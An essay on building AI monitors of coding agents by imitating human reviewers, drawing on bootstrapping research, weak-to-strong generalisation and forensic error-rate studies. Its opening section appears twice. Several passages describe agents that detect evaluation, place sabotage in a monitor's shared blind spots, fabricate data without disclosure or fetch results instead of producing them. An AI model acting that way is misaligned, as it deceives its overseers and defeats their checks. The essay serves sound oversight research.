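# Should AI monitors copy human experts whose error rates are unknown?

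## What does it mean for an AI monitor to copy an expert's workflow?

An AI monitor is a model that reviews another AI system's actions or outputs and flags or scores them. Companies that let AI agents write code use monitors because the agents produce far more than people can read. Suppose one such company asks its best security reviewer how she checks a coding agent's work, and she writes a checklist of what to look for: commands outside the task, edits to the tests, and passwords the agent had no reason to open. The company puts her checklist into a monitor's instructions, and the monitor reviews every transcript (the step-by-step record of what an agent did) the way she would. Her colleagues trust her, but nobody has tested her on transcripts with planted sabotage, so nobody knows how often she misses it. Even if the monitor follows her checklist faithfully, the company has no more reason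 to trust its accuracy than hers.

The case is invented, but most of its parts exist. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI monitor the agents they use in-house. Monitors read transcripts after the agents have acted and flag suspicious ones for human reviewers to judge. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the sort of harm a misaligned model might do. GovAI asks companies to also publish how many of the synthetic attacks that reach human reviewers get escalated, which would measure the reviewers themselves. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI points out that this means little if employees catch only the obvious cases.

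The reviewers' habits matter more as their share of the work shrinks. According to recent Anthropic figures compiled in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Nearly all flagged transcripts therefore get only an automated verdict.

### Verdicts, recorded steps, written procedures

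Workflow imitation means building a monitor to reproduce what experts do. Engineers can copy the experts' verdicts, their recorded steps, or their written procedure.

The simplest approach is to copy the expert's verdicts. Engineers collect cases that experts have already judged and train a model to give the same answers. Security operations centres, the teams that sort through a company's intrusion alerts, already use such systems. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) mentions one named AACT, which imitates analysts' actions to close harmless alerts and escalate serious ones, and the survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites it as a case from a real centre. Training on verdicts can pass on distinctions the expert never put into words, because the model can use any pattern that predicts her labels. It also passes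 on her consistent mistakes, but not the reasons behind her verdicts. Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf encountered this problem in a 2021 hospital study, recounted in *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026). Five machine-learning tools all had high reported accuracy, but none met expectations in practice. The researchers' explanation was that the labels captured the experts' "know-what" and left out their "know-how".

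Records of an expert's steps capture more of her know-how. Wei and colleagues released several thousand investigations from working security centres, each with the raw data, the analyst's actions and queries, her intermediate reasoning and her final decision. A model trained on demonstrations like these can learn where to look first, what to compare and when to stop looking. I expect mistakes about when to stop to do the most damage.

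## What does it mean for an AI monitor to copy an expert's workflow?

An AI monitor is a model that reviews the actions or outputs of another AI system and flags or scores them. Companies that let AI agents write code use monitors because the agents produce far more than people can read. Suppose one of these companies asks its best security reviewer how she checks a coding agent's work. She writes a checklist that covers commands outside the task, edits to the tests, and passwords the agent had no reason to open. The company adds the checklist to a monitor's instructions, and the monitor applies it to every transcript (the step-by-step record of what an agent did). Her colleagues trust her, but nobody has ever tested her on a set of transcripts, some with planted sabotage, and counted how many of those she missed. So nobody knows how often she misses sabotage, and a monitor that follows her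 checklist faithfully has no better claim to accuracy than she does.

The case is invented, but most of its parts exist. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, by the AI policy research institute GovAI, describes how Anthropic and OpenAI watch the agents they use in-house. Monitors read transcripts after the agents have acted and flag suspicious ones for human reviewers to judge. Both companies test their monitors with synthetic attacks, which are transcripts constructed to contain the kind of harm a misaligned model might do. GovAI asks companies to also publish how often human reviewers escalate the synthetic attacks that reach them, which would measure the reviewers themselves. OpenAI does report that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had flagged independently, but GovAI points out that this means little if employees catch only the obvious cases.

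Human review also covers very little of the work. According to recent Anthropic figures compiled in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), the company's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them. Nearly everything else gets only an automated verdict.

### Verdicts, recorded steps, written procedures

Workflow imitation means building a monitor to reproduce what experts do. Engineers can copy the experts' verdicts, recorded steps or written procedure, and the monitor gets something different from each.

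The simplest way to copy an expert's workflow is to copy her verdicts. Engineers collect cases that experts have already judged and train a model to give the same answers. Security operations centres, the teams that sort through a company's intrusion alerts, already have such systems. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *CORTEX*, mention one named AACT, which imitates analysts' actions to close harmless alerts and escalate serious ones. The survey *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites it as a case from a real centre. Training on verdicts can pass on distinctions the expert never put into words, since the model can use any pattern that predicts her labels. It also passes on her consistent mistakes, and it leaves out the reasons behind both. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) recounts a 2021 hospital study in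 which Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf encountered this problem. Five machine-learning tools all had high reported accuracy, but none met expectations in practice, and the labels captured the experts' "know-what" without their "know-how".

Recordings of an expert's steps capture more of the know-how. Wei and colleagues released several thousand investigations from working security centres, each with the raw data and the analyst's actions, queries, intermediate reasoning and final decision. A model trained on such demonstrations can learn where to look first, what to compare, and when to stop looking. Stopping too early is an easy habit to acquire. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, tested five common ways of organising an AI agent's investigation of security alerts. In four of the five, the agent dismissed at least 88% of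 the alerts that belonged to real attacks when its searches came back empty. An empty result shows only that one particular search found nothing. If human analysts had the same habit, their recordings would include it, and a monitor trained on them would probably learn it too.

A written procedure goes into the monitor's instructions as a rubric or checklist, with no training needed. One rule in CORTEX calls for action when the same user appears in two places more than 500 miles apart within too short a time to travel between them. Closer to the opening case, *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) gives an AI scanner a list of key evidence to look for in agents' transcripts, such as tool calls outside the scope of the task. One item comes from a real incident in which an agent could not run the code to generate its results tables and downloaded them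 from GitHub instead. A written procedure includes only what the expert managed to articulate, so it leaves out anything she notices without being aware of it. But anyone can read the rules and argue with them, which nobody can do with trained weights.

Builders often mix these forms. In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) interviewed senior experts, turned the interviews into written standards, had other experts label cases by those standards, and then adjusted an AI judge until it reproduced the labels. They tested this method on the quality of the sources that chatbots cite for news. When identifying bad sources, the finished judge reached a chance-corrected agreement with experts of 0.79, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The same coding agent scored 0.03 when it wrote its own rubric. The method therefore captured much of the experts' judgement,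 but this doesn't show that the judgement was right, as Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge: "Expert consensus is not the same as objective truth."

### Whether a model follows what it is shown

All this assumes that a model will follow a human procedure it is given. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) compared 48 human workers with four AI agent set-ups on 16 computer tasks, from data analysis to logo design. They recorded the workers' clicks, keystrokes and screens, and used a language model to divide the recordings into steps, each with its own sub-goal. In one task, which was to copy figures from scanned bills into a spreadsheet, an agent that could not read the bills made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so. Wang and colleagues suspect that training which rewards only a finished output encourages this, which is one argument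 for supervising steps rather than results. When they gave the agent a human workflow for the task, it extracted the data from the bills one by one, combined it at the end, and got the answer right.

That is a single demonstration. On another task, where the agent struggled to navigate a file directory, the human workflow didn't help, probably because the agent already knew the steps but couldn't carry them out. Later evidence is broader. In *SkillsBench* (2026), which covers 87 tasks and 18 agent configurations, written procedures raised success rates by an average of 16.6 percentage points, with a range of 4.1 to 25.7. In *Procedural Knowledge Improves Agentic LLM Workflows*, Hsiao, Roberts and Smith (2025) found that hand-coded procedures helped on all four of their test problems, sometimes enough for a smaller model to beat a much larger one.

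The quality of the procedure matters too. *Skill∞* (2026) reports that an agent's pass rate on SkillsBench was 45.5% with no procedure and 56.4% with human-written ones. Automatically optimised procedures raised it to 60.7%, so the human-written ones helped but could be improved. With procedures the agent wrote for itself, the rate was 42.9%, slightly worse than with none. Researchers can make these comparisons because each task has a checkable result, but the security reviewer's checklist has never been tested against such results.

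### Counting errors

Checking a reviewer or a monitor requires ground truth, which is the correct answer to a case, known independently of any examiner's or monitor's opinion. Machine-learning researchers often use the term more loosely, for whatever labels they train and test on. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, object that this treats the expert who made the labels as an oracle. They give the example of a widely used mushroom dataset that labels species of unknown edibility as poisonous. Those labels are sensible advice for foragers, but researchers have treated them as fact ever since.

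The practical way to get ground truth about sabotage is to plant the sabotage, because whoever constructed the transcript knows what is in it. For example, a monitor might be given 100 transcripts, ten of which contain planted sabotage.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

The false positive rate is the share of innocent cases that the monitor flags, here 9 out of 90, or 10%. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of bad cases that it passes, here 2 out of 10, or 20%. In forensic work, a false positive is a match declared between marks from different sources, and a miss is a true match that the examiner excludes. A single accuracy score would not show either rate. This monitor is right on 89 transcripts out of 100, while a monitor that passed every transcript without reading it would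 be right on 90.

People often confuse the false positive rate with the share of flags that are wrong. In the table, 9 of the 17 flags are wrong, which is 53%, but the false positive rate is only 10% because it is a share of all harmless transcripts, not of all flags. The gap grows as sabotage gets rarer. If both error rates stay the same but only one transcript in 1,000 contains sabotage, the monitor will raise about 100 false alarms for every transcript that contains sabotage, and more than 99% of its flags will be wrong. Wei and colleagues cite "false-positive rates approaching 99%" in security centres, which makes sense only as a share of alarms, since a true false positive rate of 99% would mean that the detectors fire at almost every harmless event.

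The distinction matters because ordinary work reveals only one of these quantities. Reviewers who check a fair sample of flags learn what share of them are wrong, but nothing about the miss rate, because the misses are among the transcripts nobody opened.

### Good, poor and unmeasured methods

An expert's method may be measured and good, meaning that someone has tested it on cases with known answers and found both error rates low enough for the job. It may be measured and poor. Or it may be unmeasured, even if people have relied on it for a long time.

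The alert study by Tsegai and colleagues shows that people can repair or drop a poor method once they know its error rate, although it tested procedures used by AI agents rather than human experts. The study ran five procedures on 1,247 alerts, 225 of which came from attacks, and all five did poorly, missing between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Some included a self-review stage, which seems sensible but made the results worse. In one procedure, it corrected 16 wrong decisions and spoiled 79 right ones. Knowing this, the researchers designed a new procedure in which a second agent challenges each proposed decision and a third rules on it. The new procedure missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It may do worse on other alerts, since they tested it on the same ones whose failures had inspired it, and 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from just two kinds of noisy scanning. The result is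 therefore very little evidence of how well the procedure would catch quiet sabotage.

When a method's error rate hasn't been measured, people have only their impressions of it, and these vary widely. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey by Murrie and colleagues, who asked 183 forensic examiners about error rates in various forensic disciplines. Some said a false positive was impossible, and others put the chance as high as one in two for pattern evidence such as marks and prints. When asked for a source, 79% could not cite one. An unmeasured method may still be excellent, and the difficult question is whether AI monitors should copy one without knowing how often it errs.

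### Why forensic science, and where the comparison fails

Forensic science is the best-documented case of experts in this position. Fingerprint and firearms examiners rely on trained judgement, and they seldom find out when they are wrong, even though a person's liberty can depend on their verdict. The National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025) explains that US courts are supposed to consider whether a method has been tested and what its error rate is. Yet in 2009 the US National Academy of Sciences concluded that much forensic evidence reached trial "without any meaningful scientific validation" (quoted in *After Uniqueness*). Testing has since begun. In one large study, *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons*, examiners were rarely wrong when they reached a definite conclusion, but they often didn't reach one.

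The most important similarity is probably the lack of feedback. Goldfarb and colleagues cite the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, who argued in 2009 that expert intuition is trustworthy where the environment is regular and the expert has had long practice with feedback. Years on the job are no substitute for that feedback. *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?* reports that studies of staff who compare faces at high volume, for example at border control, found no improvement with experience. The security reviewer may be in much the same position, since the sabotage she misses may never be discovered.

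One large difference from fingerprint examination is that a monitored AI system may adapt to its monitor's blind spots. A burglar can wear gloves, but he can't change his fingerprints to suit an examiner's blind spots. Pistillo and colleagues report that models are increasingly able to recognise when they are being evaluated and change their behaviour accordingly. An agent that could work out what a checklist covers might do damage that the checklist doesn't cover, and then a miss rate measured on planted sabotage would be too low. GovAI qualifies its own recommendations in the same way, noting that results from synthetic attacks are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones.

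## When does a copy outperform the expert, and when does it inherit the expert's mistakes?

A copy of an expert can be more accurate than the expert, even without access to correct answers. This is the best argument for building monitors from untested experts, and it dates from the 1960s. Suppose the security reviewer scores the same transcript for suspicion twice, a month apart, on a scale of 1 to 10. She might give it a 7 and then a 5 because she was tired the second time or had just read something much worse. That variation has nothing to do with the transcript, so it can only make her less accurate. A formula fitted to a few hundred of her scores would recover roughly how much weight she gives each warning sign and apply those weights identically every time.

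Psychologists call this judgmental bootstrapping, because the expert's judgement improves by its own bootstraps. (Statisticians use "bootstrapping" for something unrelated.)

### Beating experts with their own verdicts

The classic test is Goldberg (1970). *Man Versus Model of Man* reanalysed the ratings of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic patients from neurotic ones using only each patient's 11 scores on the MMPI, a personality questionnaire. The 861 patients came from seven hospitals and clinics, and each had a clear diagnosis on file. For each psychologist, Goldberg ran a linear regression that predicted that psychologist's ratings from the 11 scores. Goldberg used the diagnoses only to score the psychologists and their models.

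The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, and the typical model's had a correlation of 0.31. The gain was small, but 25 of the 29 models were more accurate than the psychologist they imitated. When Goldberg built the models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, they were still more accurate than the psychologists in 72% of the comparisons.

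Later reviews found the same pattern across many kinds of judgement. Karelaia and Hogarth (2007), in *Determinants of linear judgment*, pooled 78 papers covering 259 judgement tasks. The average correlation with the truth was 0.55 for the judges and 0.64 for models of them. They calculated the models' figure from each study's statistics and did not test the models on fresh cases, so it may be slightly too high. The models' advantage was larger when judges had little expertise and no chance to learn the task. It was also larger when the experimenter gave judges the relevant facts than when judges had to find them. A reviewer reading a long transcript has to find the relevant facts herself, so a copy of her would probably outperform her by less than the average margin.

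*The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016) examined 52 tasks and left out studies that gave judges feedback, on the grounds that people seldom get any in real work. Models did better than the judges in 42 tasks, with an average gain of 0.07. The gain was 0.12 over novices but only 0.03 over experts, with an uncertainty range that includes zero.

Kaufmann and Wittmann also report a larger gain from bootstrapping in studies with an objective criterion, such as a stock price or a temperature, than in studies that scored judges against another person's opinion (0.08 versus 0.03). But only four tasks were of the subjective kind, and the uncertainty around their gain runs from −0.19 to 0.25, so the difference could easily be chance. The more useful finding is that bootstrapping helps even when the criterion is objective, so the gain isn't just a product of scoring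 models against other people's opinions.

### What a copy gains and what it loses

An equation from 1964 explains when the copy wins. It comes from the lens model, in which a judge sees the truth only through a set of cues, such as test scores or warning signs in a transcript. Researchers fit two regressions to the same cues. One predicts the judge's verdicts and the other predicts the truth. The judge's accuracy then breaks down as follows:

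$$r_a = G\,R_e\,R_s + C\,\sqrt{1-R_e^2}\,\sqrt{1-R_s^2}$$

- $r_a$ is the judge's accuracy, meaning the correlation between her verdicts and the truth.
- $R_e$ is how well the best possible weighted sum of the cues predicts the truth. It is a property of the task, and the judge can't change it.
- $R_s$ is how well a weighted sum of the cues predicts the judge's own verdicts. Researchers usually read it as her consistency.
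- $G$ is the correlation between the two regressions' predictions. It measures how closely the judge's weights match the right ones.
- $C$ is the correlation between what the two regressions leave unexplained. It is positive when the judge has valid knowledge that a weighted sum misses, for example a combination of cues that matters only when they appear together, or a cue nobody recorded.

A model of the judge is perfectly consistent, so $R_s$ becomes 1. The second term of the equation then disappears, and the model's accuracy is $G R_e$. Compared with the judge, the model gains $G R_e(1-R_s)$ in accuracy from its consistency and loses the accuracy that the judge's extra knowledge added. For Goldberg's typical psychologist, $G$ was 0.68, $R_e$ was 0.46, $R_s$ was 0.77 and $C$ was 0.08. Consistency added about 0.07 and losing the extra knowledge subtracted about 0.05, which leaves the small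 net gain that Goldberg observed.

Copying an expert does not improve $G$. If the expert gives the wrong weight to the cues, so does the copy, and if $G$ is close to zero, even perfect consistency adds almost no accuracy. This matters a great deal for unmeasured experts, because a company can work out $R_s$ from its reviewer's verdicts alone but needs correct answers to work out $G$. Consistency is also a poor guide to whether the weights are right. After allowing for differences between tasks, Karelaia and Hogarth found that experts were more consistent than novices, but their weights matched the task no better. Goldberg found no reliable way to identify the best of his 29 psychologists without using the diagnoses, and their consistency was unrelated to their accuracy.

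It is tempting to conclude from bootstrapping's success that the experts' weights must be sound. In 1979, Dawes, in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that this doesn't follow. He and a colleague replaced the experts' weights with random ones, keeping only the direction of each cue, so that a sign of psychosis still counted towards psychosis. They did this 10,000 times for each of five tasks. On average, the random weights did about as well as the models of the experts, and equal weights did better. These are the results for the MMPI patients, from Goldberg and Dawes:

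| Who or what combined the 11 scores | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Random weights, average | 0.30 |
| Model of a typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Equal weights | 0.34 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Most accurate psychologist | 0.39 |
| Weights fitted to the diagnoses themselves | 0.46 |

The bottom row also shows that correct answers are useful where they exist, since fitting to them improved on the typical psychologist far more than copying did.

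Dawes concluded that people are good at knowing what to look for but bad at combining what they find. He cites a study of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom later died. Expert doctors examined each patient's biopsy, coded a set of features, and then rated the overall severity. Their overall ratings had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, so a model that copied those ratings would have been nearly useless for predicting survival. But a regression fitted to the survival times did predict survival from the features the same doctors had coded. This gives a company building a monitor a reason to collect reviewers' observations separately from their verdicts.

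### The corn judges

Experts can also be wrong about what to look for. In the early twentieth century, American experts judged ears of corn by eye to predict the size of the crop. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes a 1917 study in which Hughes had such experts rate 500 ears. The judges agreed substantially with one another. Hughes built a model of the typical judge that followed their ratings closely but had only a small correlation with the actual yield. The judges put too much weight on the length of the ear.

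Hughes did not report how accurate the judges were, so his study doesn't show that the model did worse than they did. But if a model follows its experts closely and barely predicts yield, the experts are unlikely to have predicted it well either. In a separate study from the same year, *Correlations between ear characters and yield in corn*, Love and Wentz (1917) found that a seed ear's length, weight and most of its other visible features were too weakly related to yield to be worth judging by. Only the ear's circumference was significantly related to yield. Corn-show judges of the period worked from scorecards that described an ideal ear, which probably explains why they agreed so well.

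Psychiatrists made the same kind of mistake in another study that Armstrong describes, in which 15 of them predicted which of 40 newly admitted patients would become violent. The more suspicious a patient seemed, the more violence they expected (a correlation of 0.49), but suspiciousness was almost uncorrelated with actual assaults (−0.03). A monitor trained on those predictions would have learned to predict more violence from suspicious patients, and averaging over all 15 psychiatrists wouldn't have helped, because they shared the mistake.

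Armstrong collected 11 comparisons between experts and models of them. The models won eight, tied two and lost one. In the one they lost, interviewers predicted how well recruits would do in the Israeli military, as measured by disciplinary offences such as desertion. The interviewers' predictions had a correlation of 0.230 with the outcome, and their models' had 0.216. Armstrong attributes this to the interviewers giving recruits credit for independence, though there was no reason to expect independence to keep them out of trouble. In such cases, he writes, models end up "applying the wrong rules more consistently".

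If the expert's rule is wrong, applying it inconsistently protects people from it. Armstrong's example is academic reviewers, who tend to be biased against surprising findings. A researcher with a surprising finding should hope that reviewers are unreliable, because one of them may then eventually let it through. Similarly, a security reviewer who wrongly trusts transcripts that end with a tidy explanation will sometimes be in a bad mood and read one properly, while a model of her will trust them every time.

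### Five experts and a blind spot

The difference between noise and shared error is easiest to see with several experts. Suppose five experts judge the same cases, choosing between two verdicts, and each is wrong 20% of the time. A monitor learns to give the majority verdict.

The majority of five experts is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong. If each expert errs on 20% of cases and their errors are independent, exactly three are wrong on 5.12% of cases, exactly four on 0.64% and all five on 0.03%, so the majority errs on about 5.8%. If they all err on the same cases, the majority errs on 20%, the same as a single expert.

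Reality is probably somewhere in between. Suppose that every expert gets the same 10% of cases wrong, and that their other errors are independent. To be wrong on 20% overall, each expert must be wrong on one in nine of the remaining cases. The majority gets only about 1.2% of those remaining cases wrong, but it also gets the shared 10% wrong, so its total error rate is about 11%.

| | One expert | Five experts | Eleven experts | Very many experts |
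|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 20% | 5.8% | 1.2% | Close to 0% |
| 10% shared blind spot | 20% | 11.0% | 10.0% | 10% |
| All errors shared | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

In the middle row, adding experts never brings the error rate below 10%. Worse, the blind spot makes the panel look more reliable, because the experts agree more often. The five experts are unanimous on 60% of cases with the blind spot, compared with about a third when their errors are independent. But one in six of those unanimous verdicts is wrong, compared with only about one in a thousand when errors are independent.

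Someone who saw only the votes would have almost no way of noticing the panel's blind spot. Five experts who each erred independently on just under 10% of cases would produce nearly the same mix of unanimous, four-to-one and three-to-two votes as this panel. An outsider who assumed independence would therefore estimate that the majority was wrong on about 0.8% of cases, when it was actually wrong on 11%. Nobody can tell which row of the table describes a given group of experts without cases whose answers are known, which is why it matters whether forensic examiners' errors repeat from one examiner to the next.

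For monitors, a blind spot that all the reviewers share can be serious even if it covers very few transcripts. If one transcript in 1,000 contains sabotage and every reviewer misses the same half of the sabotage, the blind spot covers only 0.05% of all transcripts. It would hardly show in any overall error rate, even though the miss rate for sabotage would be 50%.

### Networks that learn from many people

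Neural networks can take this kind of vote without being designed to. *Transcendence* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained small language models on chess games between people below a certain rating. Such a model learns how likely each move is among the players in its data. If it picks moves in proportion to those probabilities, it plays like a randomly chosen member of the group, and the paper proves that, under its assumptions, the model can't do better on average than the best member. But if it nearly always picks the most likely move, which researchers call low-temperature sampling, the result is close to a majority vote.

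With the vote, models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, but a model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform the players in its data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player plays somewhat like a 1500-rated player who makes random blunders, which voting removes, but that a 1500-rated player does not play like a 2000-rated player who blunders. In support of this, they found that the higher-rated group's moves varied less. If they are right, the stronger players all lack some knowledge they would need to play better, so a vote among them cannot supply it.

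Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, distinguish three ways an imitator can surpass its sources. One is by removing noise, as in the chess models. To test this, they invented many facts about fictional people and places, then simulated experts who each knew some of the facts and had random false beliefs about the rest. A language model trained on the writings of 100 experts, each of whom knew 20% of the facts, answered more than 80% of questions correctly.

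That result depends on two conditions that don't hold for a monitor. First, the false beliefs were random, so they were spread over many different wrong answers, and the right answer could get the most votes even though four experts in five were wrong. A monitor that either flags or passes a transcript has only one wrong answer, so if four reviewers in five pass a piece of sabotage, the majority vote is "pass". Second, the simulation made the experts' errors independent. Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic, noting that "nonexperts often share their misconceptions about a topic". Security reviewers who trained together, use the same checklist and discuss the same past incidents will surely share some of theirs.

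The other two ways do not depend on errors cancelling out. In skill selection, different experts know different things, and the model learns each subject mainly from the people who know it. This works if experts mostly write about what they understand. Abreu and colleagues show that with two experts, skill selection works only if the one who is better at a kind of case also tends to supply the verdicts on it. A company could arrange this by sending transcripts about network access to its network specialist instead of whoever is free. It would still need evidence that the specialist is better at judging them, and a job title is weak evidence of that.

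In skill generalisation, the model combines facts that no single expert knows all of. A monitor might learn from one reviewer which files control the build system and from another what a stolen password looks like in a log, then recognise an attack that uses both. This may be the most promising way to outperform the experts for monitors built on large language models, which already know a lot about software. But it does not correct false beliefs that all the experts share.

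### Which mistakes a student keeps

Since 2023, researchers have studied a closely related problem called weak-to-strong generalisation. A strong model, the student, learns from a weaker supervisor's labels and often becomes more accurate than the supervisor. Humans supervising a capable AI monitor may soon be the weaker party, if they aren't already, so it matters which of the supervisor's errors the student drops.

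Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, answer this exactly for a simplified student, one that learns a weighted sum of fixed features. Any error a supervisor makes splits into a part that the student's features can express and a part that they can't. The student learns the expressible part as if it were true and filters out the rest. In the simplest case, where the student fits the labels as closely as its features allow, its average squared error is

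$$\text{student's error} = A + \text{the expressible part of the supervisor's error}$$

where $A$ is the error that the student would make even with perfect labels. In one of Li and Cai's examples, supervisors with exactly the same average error, 5, produce a student with an error of 3 or of 6, depending only on whether their biggest mistakes are of a kind the student can express. An accurate supervisor can therefore be a worse teacher than an inaccurate one.

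Suppose a security reviewer reads carelessly on Friday afternoons. If the monitor's input doesn't include the time of her review, the monitor can't reproduce the pattern. Her careless verdicts will look like random noise and make the monitor at most slightly more lenient overall. But if she also goes easy on agents that explain themselves fluently, the monitor will learn that habit, because the fluency is visible in the transcript.

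Goldberg's regressions fit the same description. A weighted sum of 11 scores can express very little, so it filtered out nearly all of the psychologists' noise, along with some of their real knowledge. A large language model can express almost any regularity in a text, so it can probably keep more of an expert's subtle knowledge, and more of her prejudices, than a regression could.

Li and Cai also prove that comparing supervisors can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose every reviewer wrongly treats some kind of file access as harmless. They would give the same labels if it really were harmless, so a company that has only the labels can't tell whether the reviewers are right, however many labels it collects. Li and Cai construct two cases that can't be told apart from the labels, where training a student on a given supervisor's labels helps in one and hurts in the other. Any method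 that decides between them without access to correct answers must be wrong at least half the time in one of the two.

A supply of correct answers solves much of this problem, and it needn't be huge, because the number needed to decide how much to trust each supervisor grows with the number of supervisors, not the size of the student. But better weighting can't remove a mistake that every supervisor makes to the same degree, and answers collected at random may miss rare cases. If a certain kind of sabotage appears in one transcript in 1,000, a random sample of 500 has about a 61% chance of containing none of it, even if someone labels every transcript perfectly.

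These results hold for a linear student and one way of scoring errors, and all of Li and Cai's experiments use synthetic data. Real monitors are nonlinear networks, so the formulas are not a reliable way to predict how much error a given monitor will inherit. But the argument about shared errors doesn't depend on the student being linear, because it concerns what the labels contain rather than how a model learns from them.

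A student may also fail to outperform its supervisor when the supervisor learned on one mix of cases and labels another. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) studies supervisors that rely on a misleading cue. For example, a classifier might tell cows from camels by the background, because cows usually stand in pastures and camels in deserts. The background misleads in a minority of cases, such as a cow in a desert. If that minority makes up the same share of the supervisor's training data as of the data it later labels, then in their theory a student with enough labels always outperforms its supervisor. If the shares differ, the student may not outperform its supervisor even with unlimited labels, and the gain tends to shrink as the difference grows.

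The supervisors in Liu and colleagues' study are models, but human reviewers of AI agents are in a similar position. They learned to review on last year's agents, most of which did nothing worse than make clumsy mistakes, and they now label transcripts from more capable ones. Liu and colleagues retrained the student on only the cases where it was most confident, which consistently improved results across ten pairs of supervisors and students. This would probably do little about a blind spot that every reviewer shares, because a student that has seen only one verdict on a kind of case is likely to be confident in that verdict.

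### When the monitored system picks the case

All of these results assume that nobody picks the cases with the monitor in mind, and an AI agent that adapts to its monitor's blind spots breaks that assumption. If such an agent put all of its sabotage into a blind spot that covers 10% of ordinary cases, the monitor would still err on 11% of ordinary transcripts, but it would miss all of that agent's sabotage.

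Removing noise can make this worse. Suppose reviewers flag a certain kind of sabotage only 20% of the time, because most of them on most days mistake it for routine maintenance. If an agent tried it five times under human review, there would be about a two-in-three chance that a reviewer would flag at least one attempt. A monitor that has learned the reviewers' most common verdict would pass it every time. Removing noise helped the chess models outperform their teachers, but here it raises the miss rate from 80% to 100%.

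The company can avoid this problem by keeping more than the majority verdict. A monitor trained on many reviewers' labels can estimate what share of them would flag a transcript, and the company can set the alarm at 10% instead of 50%. The monitor would then catch the sabotage that reviewers notice one time in five, but it would also flag every harmless transcript that at least a tenth of reviewers would find suspicious. It would still miss sabotage that no reviewer ever flags, because it learns only from their labels.

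## How often are forensic experts wrong when the answer is known?

To find out whether experts' mistakes are scattered or shared, researchers have to give many experts the same cases, with known answers. Courts relied on fingerprint examiners for over a century before a mistaken match prompted the first large test of this kind. In May 2004 the FBI arrested Brandon Mayfield, an Oregon man with no connection to the Madrid train bombings, because its examiners had matched him to a fingerprint associated with the attacks. The National Institute of Justice's *The History and Legacy of the Latent Fingerprint Black Box Study* (2022) recounts that an FBI committee then reviewed the science behind fingerprint comparison and in 2006 recommended a black-box study, which gives examiners cases with known answers and scores their conclusions without asking how they reached them.

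### How a black-box study works

The researchers collect the evidence under controlled conditions, so they know where every item came from. For fingerprints, they use latent prints, the often smudged marks that fingers leave on objects, and exemplars, the cleaner prints that police take with ink or a scanner. They pair each latent print with an exemplar from the same finger or a different one, then send a random selection of pairs to practising examiners.

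An examiner first decides whether the latent print is good enough to compare. If it is, she compares the two prints and declares a match, an exclusion (the prints come from different fingers) or an inconclusive. An inconclusive counts as neither a false positive nor a miss.

The two most important precautions are to use an open set and to make the test double-blind. In an open set, some of the latents have no matching exemplar, so an examiner can't find the last few matches by elimination. Double-blind means that the examiners don't know the answers and the researchers don't know which examiner gave which verdict.

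### Fingerprints in 2011

*Accuracy and reliability of forensic latent fingerprint decisions* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2011) reported the first large study of this kind, which the FBI ran with the non-profit Noblis. The 169 examiners had a median of ten years' experience. Each judged about 100 pairs of prints from a pool of 744, of which 520 came from the same finger and 224 from different fingers. The researchers made the different-finger pairs difficult by searching an FBI database of 58 million people for prints that looked alike. The examiners made 17,121 decisions, and in 23% of them they rejected the latent print as unusable.

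The examiners made 4,083 comparisons of usable prints from different fingers and declared six false matches, all of them by just five examiners. That is a false positive rate of about 0.15% (the paper reports 0.1%), which is impressive given how hard the pairs were.

Misses were far more common. Examiners wrongly excluded 7.5% of the same-finger pairs they compared, and 85% of examiners did so at least once. Yet 65% of participants said they weren't aware of having made any wrong exclusions since their training. Neither longer experience nor professional certification was associated with a lower miss rate. Confidence was also an imperfect guide, since examiners had rated 13 of the 450 missed comparisons very easy or obvious.

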